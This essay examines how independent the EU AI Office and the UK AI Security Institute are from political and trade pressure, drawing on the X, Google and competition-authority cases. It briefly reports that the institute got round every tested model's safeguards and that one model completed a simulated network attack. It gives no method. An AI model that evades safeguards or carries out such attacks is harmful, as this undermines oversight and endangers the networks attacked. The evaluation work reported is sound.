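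The Commission said that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready, and they were in fact late. European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The United States was applying pressure too. Five days after the proposal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that Washington could cut its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. Because all these reasons favoured a delay, nobody can say how much American pressure contributed. Parliament and the member states also had to agree, so this was an open legislative decision rather than a private instruction to a regulator.

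The omnibus left the August 2026 date for the rules on general-purpose models unchanged. Those rules fall most heavily on American developers, so a Commission that mainly wanted to please Washington would have been more likely to delay them. The omnibus did delay most of the requirements for AI that governments use in policing, migration and the courts, so national leaders' own administrations will be free of those requirements for 16 months longer than planned. The AI Office's incident reports cannot fill that gap because they come from model developers.

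### Trade pressure and the case against X

The Commission's handling of X is the best available evidence of how it acts when a case angers the White House. One department, DG CNECT, runs both the X case and the AI Office, and Virkkunen now oversees both. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI.

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In July 2024 it published preliminary findings that X misled users with its paid blue ticks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. It fined X €120 million for those three failings in December 2025. Between the findings and the fine, Musk worked in the Trump administration, and the EU negotiated a trade agreement with the United States. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission was holding back its decision while the talks continued.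 The Commission said it applied its digital rules independently of trade negotiations.

Another case gives some support to the suspicion of delay. In September 2025 several news organisations reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had objected to a planned fine on Google over its advertising business. The Commission postponed the fine for a few days and then imposed it, at €2.95 billion. Commissioners decide such cases together, so a commissioner whose job is to avoid a tariff war can slow a case that the responsible department considers finished, and the same could happen to a fine on an AI developer.

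The Commission did eventually act in both cases, and it continued to act after the United States retaliated against individuals. Later in December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had opened the case against X, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. A month later the Commission opened another investigation of X, over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people. The bans still matter to anyone who receives AI reports, because protection from dismissal does not protect an official from punishment by a foreign government.

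The Commission's handling of X looks more like political delay than political suppression. Delaying a warning about a model already in use does more harm than delaying a fine, which may be tolerable. The public knew the substance of the case against X from July 2024, when the Commission published its preliminary findings, but the Commission has published nothing comparable about OpenAI or Anthropic.

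Political leaders in Brussels have so far mostly wanted the AI Act's model rules enforced. Virkkunen continued to call for an international safety agreement after Trump dismissed AI's existential risks as a "hoax", although in September the commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage. Uuk also records that Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was too weak. The AI Office has therefore been doing roughly what its commissioner asked, and there is no known case of it reaching a conclusion that she would have preferred to keep quiet.

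### What the British institute has published

Britain's AI Security Institute has published far more about frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and reported that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. The report presented most of these results without naming the companies. That month, the institute's researchers and academic colleagues also published an experiment in *Science* with nearly 77,000 people. They found that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

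The institute has also continued to publish reports that name individual models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. CAISI listed no reports on American companies' models during this period. In July the institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

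The institute got access to Mythos although it had no legal power to demand it. Anthropic presumably trusted the institute's engineers or valued their opinion. By contrast, The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The AI Office can now compel access, so this difference may not last.

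These publications show that a testing body inside a government department can publish. They are weaker evidence that such a body will publish findings its political leaders dislike. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and the institute confirmed it. The institute's finding about safeguards was less welcome to developers, but it named none of them, so no single company was much embarrassed. Neither finding damaged a British minister, and none of the institute's well-known publications has done so. A critical report on an AI tool that ministers had bought for the benefits system would be a much harder test of the institute's willingness to publish.

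Ministers have influenced what the institute studies. When they renamed it in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came three days after a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation of AI. The government said that a small body should concentrate on the gravest dangers, which is sensible in itself. But research on bias could also have embarrassed British departments, which use AI to make decisions about people. The institute's later experiment on political persuasion suggests that its researchers kept some freedom under the new remit.

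### What protects the institute

The institute has more money and expertise than the AI Office. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

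Staff like these give the institute some protection against interference, because many could quickly find other jobs and would be hard to replace. Its reputation also helps, since ministers from both main parties have presented it as a British success, and a row over a suppressed result would undermine that claim. Developers would also have less reason to cooperate with the institute if nobody believed its findings.

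The institute has survived one change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives created it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. That was a mild test, because Labour supported the project and had promised to give it a legal basis. A government that saw safety testing as an obstacle to growth, or wanted favours from an American president who did, could cut the institute's budget or require clearance for each publication. The institute's reputation would make this more embarrassing for ministers but could not prevent it.

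Ministers also have growing ties to the companies the institute tests. The government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 that covered using their AI in public services. The OpenAI agreement also covered investment in Britain and sharing technical information with the institute. These ties may improve the institute's access, but they also mean a damaging finding about either company could embarrass the minister in charge of the institute.

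### The competition authority's chair

British ministers have shown they will replace the head of a regulator that has much stronger legal protection than Britain's AI institute has. On 21 January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink left as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and polices market power, roughly halfway through a five-year term. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth and had reportedly found the CMA's ideas disappointing. Chancellor Rachel Reeves said he had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had previously run Amazon's British business.

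Like most of the agency heads who lost political support in Hanretty and Koop's study, Bokkerink formally resigned, so ministers never had to state a legal ground for removing him. For-cause protection helps little if the official does not insist on it, and few people want to run an agency when the ministers who control its budget openly want them gone.

Even so, in July 2025 an independent group within the authority concluded that competition in cloud computing was not working well. It recommended that the authority consider special rules for Microsoft and Amazon, the new chair's former employer. The authority's board decided to wait until 2026 before choosing whether to investigate the two companies. In October 2025, however, the authority gave Google and Apple a special legal status that allows it to regulate their conduct.

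After Bokkerink's departure, the authority continued to disclose its findings but acted on one of them more slowly. The delay may reflect limited staff or a policy of taking cases in order, but ministers had also openly asked for a more growth-minded approach. The finding about Amazon came from an inquiry group that reaches its own decisions and is the part of the authority best protected from the chair, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent group.

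### Disclosure in Brussels and London

| | AI Office | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from developers | Receives them by law; has confirmed to journalists whether some arrived | No legal right to them |
| Test results for named frontier models | None announced by early December 2026 | Several, including Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 |
| General findings | Overviews for the AI Board and Advisory Forum | A public report on trends; research papers |
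| Other publications | Guidance and procedure, including a workshop report on evaluators' independence | Testing methods and tools |
| Access to models | Compulsory since August 2026 | Voluntary |

The two bodies have acted differently partly because they have different jobs. The AI Office may have to fine the companies it questions, so it must protect their right to a defence and avoid announcing conclusions before hearing from them. The institute cannot punish anyone, so it can speak sooner. But it depends on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to soften or anonymise its results. The AI Office does not have that reason. Its published evaluations could eventually be blunter and better informed than the institute's.

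Confidentiality makes the two records hard to compare fairly. The institute publishes only some of its results, and outsiders do not know how many it has withheld or who decided to withhold them. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may be searching or superficial, and the answers are private. Uuk reports that the Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders in November to make sure the Commission follows up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also want the EU to verify developers' claims itself, since the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare.
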